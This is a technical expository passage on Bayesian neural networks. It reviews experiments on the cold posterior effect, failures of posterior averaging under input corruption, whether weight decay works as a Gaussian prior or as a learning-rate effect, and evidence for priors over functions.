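Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posteriors of a ResNet-20 classifying CIFAR-10 images and a CNN-LSTM, a network with convolutional and recurrent layers, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Their sampler resembles ordinary training on small batches, but adds random noise at each step so that the weights keep moving around the posterior. On CIFAR-10, predictions averaged over the samples were 88.2% accurate, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained in the usual way.

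They then sampled from a sharpened posterior,

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. At $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. At $T=0.1$ every example counts ten times and the variance of a Gaussian prior falls to a tenth. As $T$ approaches zero, only the MAP estimate remains. Image accuracy improved at temperatures below 0.1, and even at 0.0001 the averaged predictions were better than the single network's. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues named this the cold posterior effect.

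Temperature cannot change the point estimates in the example of the hundred noisy means, because sharpening that posterior multiplies each variance by $T$ but leaves each posterior mean unchanged. A network's average prediction, however, generally differs from its prediction at the average weights, so temperature can change its accuracy.

Wenzel and colleagues checked the sampler before blaming the prior. They tested it on tiny networks with data generated from the prior, where $T=1$ must be best on average. $T=1$ did best with their sampler, and the results agreed with those of a more exact method. Extrapolating to infinitely many samples did not close the gap on the real tasks.

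The prior looked like a more likely cause of the effect. The experiments used a prior variance of 1 for every weight, and a network drawn from that prior assigned nearly all the training images to the same few classes. The single image network used a penalty at least 100 times stronger than this prior implies, so its prior differed as well as its training method. But the effect persisted at every prior variance tried, and in fully connected networks it became stronger with more layers or more units per layer. This is a difficulty for the view that overparameterised networks generalise because of the posterior, since larger networks needed a greater departure from it.

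### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at full scale

A year later, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that needs much more computation. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface whose height is the penalised loss. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path in small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the path. Every step uses the whole training set, so there is no small-batch noise.

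They ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips. For CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps and about an hour. Three separate runs produced 720 samples, after discarding the first 50 from each run, and made about 60 million passes through the data in total. Ordinary training of one network took 500 passes. The table gives accuracy on the normal test images and on copies that Hendrycks and Dietterich had corrupted with noise, blur and other distortions:

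| Method | Normal images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| One network, ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Average of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Small-batch sampler with added noise | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Independent Gaussian for each weight | 86.5% | 75.4% |

On normal images, the full posterior did best without sharpening. The training set had 40,960 images, so the network was overparameterised by a factor of more than six, yet it generalised well with a plain Gaussian prior. Small-batch noise can't explain that generalisation, because the sampler has none. This is among the best evidence that averaging over a network's posterior is enough for good generalisation, at least on this task.

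This result isn't evidence that the method beats normal practice, because Izmailov and colleagues left out data augmentation (adding randomly flipped or shifted copies of the training images) to keep the likelihood well defined. With augmentation and all 50,000 images, the single network in the 2020 experiments had reached 92.2%.

The sampler also outperformed the alternatives on the film reviews, where the CNN-LSTM had far more weights than there were reviews. Of the temperatures compared, $T=1$ gave the highest accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues ran the earlier team's code with its default settings and got 85.5% at $T=1$, compared with the 81% originally reported. The apparent need for sharpening on this task may therefore have come partly from the sampler settings the earlier team used.

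Nobody can prove that such a sampler has covered the whole posterior, but one check is to compare the variation between separate runs with the variation within each run. The two were close for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the reviews. Agreement was weaker for the weights, some of which differed greatly between runs.

The form of the prior made little difference. On the reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. Izmailov and colleagues also tried a wide range of Gaussian variances, all of which gave better results than the single network. They conclude that the architecture does more than the weight prior to determine which functions are probable. This supports a Bayesian explanation of generalisation, but not one that relies on the regularisation penalty.

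As with Kim and colleagues' language models, the best setting for averaging many networks differed from the best setting for using only one. For the reviews, tuning on validation data gave a prior variance of 1/40 for sampling, whereas the weight decay chosen for ordinary training corresponds to a variance of 1/3.

### Augmentation and the likelihood

To find out why their results differed from the earlier ones, Izmailov and colleagues ran the 2020 image code with and without augmentation. They also swapped batch normalisation, a standard layer that makes each image's output depend on the others in its batch, for a version that treats images separately:

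| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T=1$ | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Separate | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Separate | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Sharpening helped only with augmentation, regardless of the normalisation. Wenzel and colleagues had already tried removing both features, but their result was less clear. Accuracy was 87.8% at $T=0.02$ and 87.1% at $T=1$, and the log loss was about the same.

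One explanation is that augmentation gives each image too little weight in the likelihood. The usual code averages the log-likelihood over an image's altered copies, so the image counts once however many copies there are. If an image and its copies carry as much information as five separate images, the likelihood is too weak by a factor of five, and a temperature of 0.2 would restore it. Immer and colleagues made a similar correction by counting the likelihood five times.

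Researchers disagree about whether this correction is right. Wenzel and colleagues treat the averaged log-likelihood as a lower bound, like the one dropout optimises, and conclude that the number of examples should stay as it is. Nabarro and colleagues later built augmentation into the model in a more principled way and still found a cold posterior effect.

### Misjudged label noise

CIFAR-10 has few labelling errors, but the standard likelihood only weakly favours confident predictions. For a single image, raising the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the posterior density by only 1.1. If the weight settings that give less confident predictions are sufficiently more numerous, most draws will come from them, as though the labels were noisy. At $T=0.1$, the same change in probability multiplies the density by 2.6.

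Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, tested whether a wider Gaussian prior would solve this. Wider priors produce more confident networks before training, but for ResNet-20 trained with augmentation, the standard posterior had low confidence at every prior width. Sharpened posteriors could reach 99% confidence even when networks drawn from the prior were barely more confident than a random guess.

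They replaced the sharpening with a prior on the network's predictions for the training images, adapting an idea of Kapoor and colleagues. For predicted class probabilities $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_K$, its log density is, apart from a constant,

$$(\alpha-1)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\hat y_k .$$

With α below 1, the prior makes confident predictions more probable. For two classes and α = ½, its density is five times higher at probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 than at an even split. The prior doesn't use the labels, so it favours confidence in a wrong answer as much as in a right one, and the likelihood has to distinguish them.

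The prior density grows without limit as a prediction approaches certainty, which makes the posterior improper. Marek and colleagues fixed this by capping the density. At $T=1$, the capped prior nearly matched the accuracy of a cold posterior, although training was sometimes unstable unless it started from a trained network. A valid prior can therefore provide most of the accuracy gained by sharpening the posterior. However, this is a prior on predictions, and no amount of ordinary weight decay is equivalent to it.

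Aitchison traces the missing confidence to how people build data sets. Suppose three people label every image independently, and the data set keeps only the images they all agree on. If each person gives a certain label with probability $p$, all three give it with probability $p^3$, so the agreed label should count three times in the likelihood. In this case a cold likelihood is correct. But the data set was curated the same way with or without augmentation, so curation alone can't explain the results in the table above. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also describes curation as only part of the explanation.

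### What trained weights look like

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for a better prior by measuring the weights of networks trained without a penalty. In a fully connected network for handwritten digits, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and were closer to a Laplace distribution. In ResNet-20, the weights had heavy tails in the early layers but were nearly Gaussian in the later ones. The clearest pattern in convolutional networks was that weights at neighbouring positions within a 3 × 3 filter tended to have similar values. No prior that treats the weights as independent can express that pattern.

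They then sampled posteriors under priors with these features. In the correlated prior, the correlation between two weights in a filter falls exponentially with distance: it is 0.37 for adjacent positions and 0.24 for diagonal neighbours. This resembles hierarchical modelling done by hand, since they chose the form of the prior after looking at fitted weights.

In fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors usually lowered the test error and removed or reversed the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, heavy tails reduced the effect but generally worsened predictions. The correlated prior improved ResNet-20, but mostly at low temperatures, so the cold posterior effect became slightly larger. The effect almost disappeared when Fortuin and colleagues turned off augmentation. A poor prior therefore explains the effect well in their fully connected networks, but much less well in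 ResNet-20.

*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) explains why researchers have not settled on a single cause, because each of the three factors in its title can produce the effect by itself. For example, the effect grows when researchers train on smaller subsets of a data set, as expected if the prior is wrong and there are too few examples to outweigh it.

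All of these causes can lead to underfitting, and *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that without underfitting there is no cold posterior effect. So when sharpening helps, the posterior fits the training data too loosely, even in a network with more weights than examples, where the usual worry is overfitting. But this does not show what causes the underfitting, and in 2026 Arnstad and colleagues still listed augmentation, misjudged noise and unsuitable priors as competing explanations.

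### Weights on blank pixels

On the corrupted images, the full posterior lost its advantage. It did about as well as one ordinarily trained network and much worse than an average of 50 such networks. The approximations in the table, which take less compute and should be further from the true posterior, all did better. On heavily pixelated images, the posterior average was right 44% of the time and a MAP estimate 69%.

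Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain this with the standard images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black and have the value zero. A first-layer weight $w$ attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights $w'$, then

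$$p(w,w'\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w')\,p(w')\,p(w),$$

and the posterior for $w$ is the same as its prior. Each posterior draw gives the blank pixel a random weight. This does no harm as long as the pixel stays blank.

Now suppose noise sets 100 blank pixels to 1, and the prior variance is 0.2. The random weights add a quantity with a standard deviation of about 4.5 to the input of every hidden unit. Averaging over many draws doesn't remove the problem, because a ReLU unit cuts off negative inputs but passes positive ones. A unit that should receive an input of −1 and output 0 now outputs 1.3 on average. The MAP estimate isn't affected, because the penalty has set all 100 weights to zero.

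The same thing happens whenever the training inputs don't vary in some direction. If two pixels are always equal, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. The difference keeps its prior spread in the posterior, while the MAP estimate sets it to zero. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to the digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. Accuracy fell sharply for the posterior average but hardly at all for the MAP estimate. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. Convolutional networks have the same weakness when the small image patches their filters cover don't vary in some direction. A convolutional network trained on handwritten digits was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate on photographs of house numbers with posterior averaging than with the MAP estimate.

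Averages of separately trained networks avoid this problem because each network is close to a MAP estimate. The average prediction of a linear model avoids it too, because the random contributions cancel. In a network, the problem can arise even if nobody deliberately changes the inputs. Some input directions in a very small training set will be constant by chance and then vary in the test data, and Izmailov and colleagues found cases with little data in which the MAP estimate did better than averaging over the posterior.

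Neither of the two remedies worked reliably. A Laplace prior did not help. On digits with added fog or altered brightness, a convolutional network with that prior did no better than guessing, while an average of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Sharpening the posterior to $T=0.01$ helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average.

Izmailov and colleagues had more success with a prior whose variance depends on the inputs, an idea that Wakayama's prior for regression also uses. For first-layer weights, the prior variance along each direction is $\alpha s^2+\epsilon$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the training inputs in that direction and ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, the contribution of the 100 blank pixels would have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 4.5. This prior made the networks more robust to most corruptions and often competitive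 with averages of separate networks, though they did worse than the MAP estimate on images with altered contrast.

A hierarchical prior that learned a separate scale for each pixel would not have solved the problem. A pixel that is always blank provides no information about its own scale, so the scale would follow its hyperprior. The modeller has to supply the assumption that weights in unused directions should be small. The usual Gaussian prior does not include this assumption, since it gives a weight on a blank pixel the same scale as any other. Weight decay sets these weights to zero only because training maximises the posterior. Its success on noisy digits is therefore not evidence that the corresponding prior is good, even though the same prior works well on ordinary test images.

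## Whether weight decay works as a prior

Weight decay can be written as a Gaussian prior, but that doesn't show that it helps because it is a prior. It might help for an unrelated reason, such as changing how training moves through weight space, and a good deal of evidence since 2016 suggests that it does.

### Memorising random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with 1.6 million weights, fitted all 50,000 random labels with no change to its training settings. It classified 9.8% of test images correctly, no better than guessing. With the true labels and no explicit regularisation, the same network classified 85.8% correctly.

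Weight decay did not generally prevent memorisation. Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, though AlexNet, an older convolutional network, did not. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without regularisation and 87.8% with weight decay.

A rough calculation shows why a Gaussian prior allows this. With 50,000 images and λ = 0.0005, the penalty in nats is 12.5 times the sum of the squared weights. Guessing among ten labels gives a total loss of about 115,000 nats. Memorising therefore has the higher posterior density as long as the squared weights add up to less than about 9,200, which in a network of this size means a typical weight below about 0.075.

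If weight decay were the main reason these networks generalise, removing it should do great damage. The table gives test accuracy on true labels:

| Network and data | Augmentation | With weight decay | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | No | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 81.2% | 79.7% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | No | 77.4% | 76.1% |
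| Larger Inception, ImageNet | No | 67.2% | 59.8% |

Weight decay raises test accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 7.4 on ImageNet. On ImageNet it also lowers training accuracy from 99.5% to 90.6%, as one would expect of a penalty that limits overfitting. But test accuracy without it is still 59.8%, far above the 0.1% from guessing, so most of the generalisation comes from something else.

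*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from these experiments that deep networks lack a simple model class, even in an effective sense. This rules out explanations that rely on limited capacity, but not a soft preference of the kind Wilson describes, provided the preference doesn't depend on the penalty.

Networks trained on true and random labels differ in the structure of their inner layers, even though the penalty does not distinguish them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the test and found that the inner layers had low rank with true labels, meaning they combined their inputs in only a few independent ways, and much higher rank with random labels. Even without weight decay, the inner layers became aligned during training on true labels. On random labels, the alignment appeared and then disappeared.

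### What training prefers without a penalty

Training can favour small weights even without the penalty. Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and answer 5. Many pairs of weights fit exactly. Every gradient points along (1, 2), so training that starts from zero can only reach multiples of (1, 2), and it stops at (1, 2) because no other multiple fits. This is the minimum-norm fit, the limit of the Gaussian-prior estimate as the penalty goes to zero. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues prove the general version for linear models.

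If training starts from (4, −2) instead, it stops at (5, 0), which fits equally well but has larger weights. A little weight decay would gradually bring the weights close to (1, 2). In a linear model, then, the distinctive effect of the penalty is to make the solution independent of where training starts.

However, a small norm is a poor guide to which model will generalise better. On the handwritten digits, the minimum-norm fit with a standard kernel had a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets lowered the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. The better features mattered more than the size of the weights, and adding a squared penalty improved neither model.

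### A penalty with no minimum

In many modern networks the penalty has a more basic problem. Batch normalisation takes a unit's total input $z=w\cdot x$, subtracts its mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's weights by a positive constant α changes nothing:

$$\frac{\alpha z-\operatorname{mean}(\alpha z)}{\operatorname{sd}(\alpha z)}=\frac{z-\operatorname{mean}(z)}{\operatorname{sd}(z)}.$$

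The training loss therefore depends on the direction of $w$ but not on its length. Halving the weights leaves the loss unchanged and cuts their penalty to a quarter. This can be repeated indefinitely, and at $w=0$ the formula divides zero by zero, so the penalised loss has no minimum and there is no MAP estimate. Practical code adds a tiny constant to the denominator for numerical stability. This creates a minimum, but its position depends on the constant. Rescaling a unit in an ordinary ReLU network doesn't cause this problem, because the total penalty has a minimum over the possible rescalings.

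The full posterior still exists, but the width of the prior does not affect which functions are more probable. A draw from a Gaussian with equal variances is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever the variance, so prior standard deviations of 0.2 and 20 give a normalised layer exactly the same distribution over functions. The marginal likelihood is therefore the same for every prior variance τ². The simplest hierarchical model cannot learn the penalty strength for these layers, because MacKay's method has no single maximum to find and the data never update a hyperprior on τ².

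A finer hierarchy works better as a prior because it can give the weights on different inputs to a layer different variances, as automatic relevance determination does. This makes some weight directions more probable than others. The ratios between the variances affect the function, even though their overall level doesn't.

### Weight decay as a learning rate

Weight decay nevertheless helps networks with batch normalisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. Weight decay raised its accuracy from 85.5% to 86.6% without batch normalisation and from 86.1% to 90.7% with it. The gain was larger with batch normalisation, even though the penalty then places no real constraint on the function.

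Their explanation is that the length of the weights sets how far each training step turns them. If doubling $w$ doesn't change the loss, the loss changes half as fast per unit of distance, so the gradient is proportional to $1/\lVert w\rVert$. The same step also turns a long vector less than a short one. Combining the two effects gives an effective learning rate of

$$\frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

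A weight vector of length 10 therefore turns a hundred times more slowly than one of length 1 in the same direction.

Without weight decay, the vectors keep getting longer. The gradient is at right angles to $w$, since moving along $w$ doesn't change the loss, and by Pythagoras' theorem every step adds to the length. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' network this reduced the effective learning rate by a factor of 10 over the first 50 passes through the data. Weight decay counteracts the growth. For plain gradient descent, the two balance when

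$$2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2=\frac{\eta^2g^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

where $g$ is the size of the gradient at length 1. Each step then turns the weights by about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ radians. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians, or about half a degree.

In this formula λ matters only through its product with the learning rate. The learning rate does not appear in the Bayesian formula, λ = 1/(nτ²), because a prior and a posterior don't depend on the method used to search for good weights.

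Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by training a network without weight decay on CIFAR-100 and rescaling the weights of its normalised layers after each pass to match the lengths in a network with weight decay. This rescaling leaves the network's current predictions unchanged and affects only the size of later training steps. It removed almost all of the difference in test accuracy between the two networks, and applying weight decay to the final layer, which had no normalisation, removed the rest. Weight decay on the final layer alone made little difference. A prior over functions cannot explain the effect of an operation that leaves the function unchanged, so in these networks weight decay worked mostly by changing the effective learning rate.

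### Equal penalised loss, unequal test error

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues provide more direct evidence against the MAP account in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023). They trained an 18-layer residual network several times with different initial learning rates, then lowered the rate to the same small value in every run after 250 passes through the data. Three runs ended with the same training loss and the same total squared weight, but their test errors differed. Only runs that started with a large learning rate achieved the best results.

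Those runs have the same posterior density under any Gaussian prior with one shared variance. Adding a hyperprior on that variance leaves their densities equal, because the penalty still depends only on the total squared weight. A prior with a separate scale for each layer or unit could give the runs different densities if that total were distributed differently across layers or units. Someone who averages over the posterior could also object that equal density at two points doesn't imply equal probability in the regions around them. The result therefore refutes the claim that the penalised loss explains generalisation, but it doesn't refute every Bayesian account.

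D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that weight decay keeps the noise in small-batch training alive. When a network can fit every label, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy by making its weights larger, and as the loss approaches zero the gradients and their noise vanish too. Weight decay holds the weights back, so with a large learning rate the loss settles above zero and the noise persists. They propose that training then behaves, on average, as if the objective contained an extra term:

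$$\text{penalised loss}+\eta\,\sigma^2\lVert J\rVert^2,$$

where σ measures the scale of the noise and $J$ records how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in the weights. In their experiments, a larger product of learning rate and weight decay gave a smaller $J$. Test error was lowest along a curve where the product was constant, at about 0.005 on Tiny ImageNet, and rose on either side.

Exponentiating the extra term would turn it into a prior, but that prior would depend on the learning rate. The conjecture is also unproven. It describes a running average of the weights, and when the researchers lowered the learning rate instead of averaging, the relation between the learning rate and $J$ reversed.

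### Lower training loss in language models

Large language models are often trained on each passage only once, so a prior has little overfitting to prevent. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with 124 million weights in this way and found almost no gap between training and test loss, even without weight decay. Yet weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 lowered the final training loss.

A penalty can't lower the training loss by changing which weights are optimal, because the minimum of the unpenalised loss is already the lowest possible. The benefit must come from reaching good weights sooner. To check, the researchers switched weight decay off and adjusted the learning rate at every step to match the effective rate of the penalised runs. The whole loss curve then matched that of the penalised runs. For Adam-like algorithms the effective rate is about $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$ instead of $\eta/\lVert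 w\rVert^2$, because they take steps of roughly the same size however large the gradient is.

The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a faster format that keeps 7 bits for the fraction, the run without weight decay diverged. Preventing such divergence is a good practical reason to use weight decay, but is unrelated to beliefs about the weights.

D'Angelo and colleagues write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". This is an overstatement, and the "seldom" in their conclusion fits the evidence better. They cite a gain of 1–2% from the earlier ImageNet experiment, but the gain without augmentation was 7.4 points. Kim and colleagues also found that much stronger weight decay reduces overfitting when text is scarce and training repeats it many times.

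### Other algorithms and the curvature of the loss

With algorithms such as Adam, adding a squared penalty to the loss and shrinking the weights directly are different operations, and only the penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that direct shrinking generalised better wherever the two differed, even though it lacks the penalty's exact Bayesian interpretation.

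Their second mechanism gives more support to the view of weight decay as a prior. K-FAC is a training algorithm that rescales each step using an estimate of the loss's curvature. For a linear network with standardised, uncorrelated inputs, weight decay under one version of K-FAC penalises the squared sensitivity of the outputs to the inputs. In VGG16, a nonlinear image network, it lowered this sensitivity from 498 to 51, compared with 564 to 142 under ordinary gradient descent. Without batch normalisation, it also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.9% to 89.8%. Here weight decay favours functions whose outputs change slowly as the input changes, but this preference depends on the training algorithm as well as the penalty.

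The third mechanism applies to K-FAC in networks with batch normalisation. K-FAC adds a constant to its curvature estimate for numerical stability. As the weights grow, the curvature shrinks, until the constant dominates and the method behaves like ordinary gradient descent. Weight decay keeps the weights small enough for the curvature estimate to be useful.

Saether, Kolic and colleagues examined the curvature of the loss in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (May 2026). If the loss has curvature $s$ in some direction, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta s$, so steps overshoot by growing amounts once $s$ exceeds $2/\eta$. Curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about this limit, then hovers there. A penalty of strength λ adds λ to the curvature, so one would expect it to lower the limit on $s$ by λ, which is a change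 from 100 to 99.98 when η = λ = 0.02.

In a small fully connected network, the curvature settled at about 80 instead. Saether and colleagues attribute this to weight decay shrinking the weights as a whole. If the loss is more sharply curved where the weights are large, shrinking them steadily lowers the curvature, and when weight decay exceeds a critical strength, this effect outweighs the tendency of training to raise the curvature. In convolutional networks, weight decay damped the oscillations around the limit but did not lower the level around which the curvature oscillated. It delayed the rise in curvature in both kinds of network.

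Individual steps still often increased the loss, so training was not stable in the usual sense even though curvature was lower. The experiments used 5,000 images and full-batch gradient descent, and they measured training behaviour more than generalisation. But they show that the penalty can change the solution a thousand times more than expected from its own curvature, an effect that a static comparison of penalties and priors would not reveal.

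### A prior over functions

A Bayesian can reply that these objections concern the wrong prior. Many weight settings compute the same function, and predictions depend only on the function. The prior probability of a function $f$ is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes it. Conditioning on a perfect fit to the training set $S$ gives

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

for every function that fits, and zero for the rest. $P(S)$ is the probability that random weights reproduce all the training labels, which is the marginal likelihood again. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that this prior strongly favours simple functions, and reported that two training algorithms found functions about as often as the posterior predicts.

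Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this on larger problems in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a fully connected network with about 1.9 million weights on 10,000 images to tell even digits from odd ones. They did this a million times from different random starts, stopped each run when the network first fit the training data perfectly, and recorded its answers on the same 100 test images. They counted each pattern of 100 answers as one function, so about 10³⁰ functions fit the training data. They estimated the posterior by drawing a million samples from the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide network.

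The two methods agreed closely. A few tens of functions received 90% of the probability under both, and for these the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. In 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples, the resulting function was one that both methods found. Test error averaged 1.88% for training and 1.61% for the posterior. Tests with convolutional networks, film reviews and several other training algorithms gave similar, though sometimes looser, agreement.

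The prior for this posterior comes from the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, not from weight decay. The experiment therefore supports a Bayesian explanation of generalisation that doesn't rely on weight decay, as does Izmailov and colleagues' posterior sampling.

This prior also passes the random-label test. Mingard and his co-authors bound test error at roughly $-\log P(S)/n$, where $P(S)$ is the probability that random weights reproduce the labels of the $n$ training examples. For 10,000 examples, a bound of 5% requires this probability to be at least $e^{-500}$. The probabilities of all $2^{10{,}000}$ possible labellings add up to 1, so a typical random labelling has a probability of about $2^{-10{,}000}$ or less. Its bound is about 69% or more, which is higher than the 50% error expected from guessing.

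It is less clear why training should resemble posterior sampling. Gradient descent with added noise of the right size eventually samples the posterior, and *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that such a sampler visits each minimum in proportion to its marginal likelihood. It therefore favours a broad minimum over an equally deep narrow one. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that ordinary training with a constant learning rate also settles into a stable distribution, but how close that distribution is to the posterior depends on the tuning parameters. Neither result covers runs that stop at the first perfect fit. For those, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue more loosely that if one function occupies vastly more of weight space than another, training from a random start is also more likely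 to reach it.

### Where training departs from the posterior

The same experiments contain evidence against a complete identification of the two. With cross-entropy loss and the Adam algorithm, the average test error on the digits depended on the training settings:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | Standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | Standard | 2.67% |
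| 512 | Four times standard | 2.14% |

The posterior is the same in every row, yet the error more than doubles between the first and the third. Raising the learning rate largely cancels the effect of a larger batch, as expected if gradient noise were responsible. With squared-error loss, larger batches did better, so the noise doesn't always help.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues call these second-order effects. They distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how to make a network that already generalises do better. The distinction is fair, since all four errors are tiny compared with the 50% from guessing. But practitioners mostly care about the second question, which is where weight decay has its effect.

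The agreement also weakened when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The trained networks then had a test error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior. Functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the training runs. Training behaves like posterior sampling when a few functions dominate the posterior, and much less so when the probability is spread over many. In his Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) restricts the claim to wide networks and links its breakdown to feature learning, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

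### Changing the prior over functions

A stronger test is to change the prior and see whether generalisation changes as predicted. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did this with Boolean functions that assign 0 or 1 to every string of seven bits. They trained a ten-layer network on 64 of the 128 possible strings and had it predict the values for the rest. When the network uses tanh activation, drawing its initial weights from a wider Gaussian weakens its preference for simple functions.

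The number of functions with complexity $K$, measured by how far one can compress their list of outputs, grows roughly as $2^K$. With the narrower weights, the prior probability of each function falls roughly as $2^{-K}$, so the two cancel and no level of complexity dominates. If the probability fell only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the network would be 256 times more likely to start with a function of complexity 80 than one of complexity 40. The widest weights tested had a similar problem. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than average, but the network mostly produced complex functions and predicted simple targets much worse.

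To predict the outcome of training, they multiplied the prior by the probability that a function with error rate ε fits $m$ random examples, $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. A function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs has a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. The product matched the main trends in how complex the learned functions were, for several target functions and both widths of the initial weight distribution. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution also worsened predictions on digits and CIFAR-10 images.

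This is good evidence that a prior over functions affects generalisation, though changing the initial weights also changes where training starts. It doesn't show that the Gaussian penalty works as a prior in the way intended. In ReLU networks, the width of the weight distribution hardly changed the preference for simple functions. This is expected because, without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant only scales the output by a positive factor, which leaves the predicted class unchanged.

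### Weight decay and short formulas

Mingard's thesis describes a network in which weight decay does act as a prior over functions. Each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden unit tests whether certain bits have certain values. The output is 1 if any unit matches, so the network computes an OR of ANDs, which a global switch can negate. For example, "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true" becomes ($a$ AND NOT $b$) OR ($b$ AND NOT $a$), which mentions variables four times and so needs four nonzero weights.

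The sum of the squared first-layer weights is therefore the length of the formula, and the smallest sum that can express a function is the length $K(f)$ of its shortest formula. If the smallest settings dominate, weight decay multiplies the posterior by a simple factor:

$$P_\lambda(f\mid S)\;\propto\;e^{-\lambda K(f)}\,P_0(f\mid S).$$

The posterior without weight decay, $P_0$, already favours functions with short formulas, and weight decay strengthens that preference. The size of the weights here is related to the function they compute, unlike in a normalised layer.

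Mingard sampled this posterior for functions of seven bits. One target function, whose shortest formula has 32 terms, indicates whether an odd number of the first four bits are 1. Without weight decay, test accuracy reached 89%. With λ = 0.01, the network found the shortest formula and classified every unseen string correctly. This improvement seems too large for the formula above to explain. At this λ, a difference of 100 terms between two functions' shortest formulas changes their relative odds by a factor of only 2.7. Either the approximation misses part of the effect or the experiment scaled the penalty differently.

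Ordinary gradient descent can't train a network with such discrete weights, but a greedy search that resembles it gave similar results. Weight decay stopped helping when the answer depended on five or more bits in this way, because even the shortest formula then has at least 80 terms.
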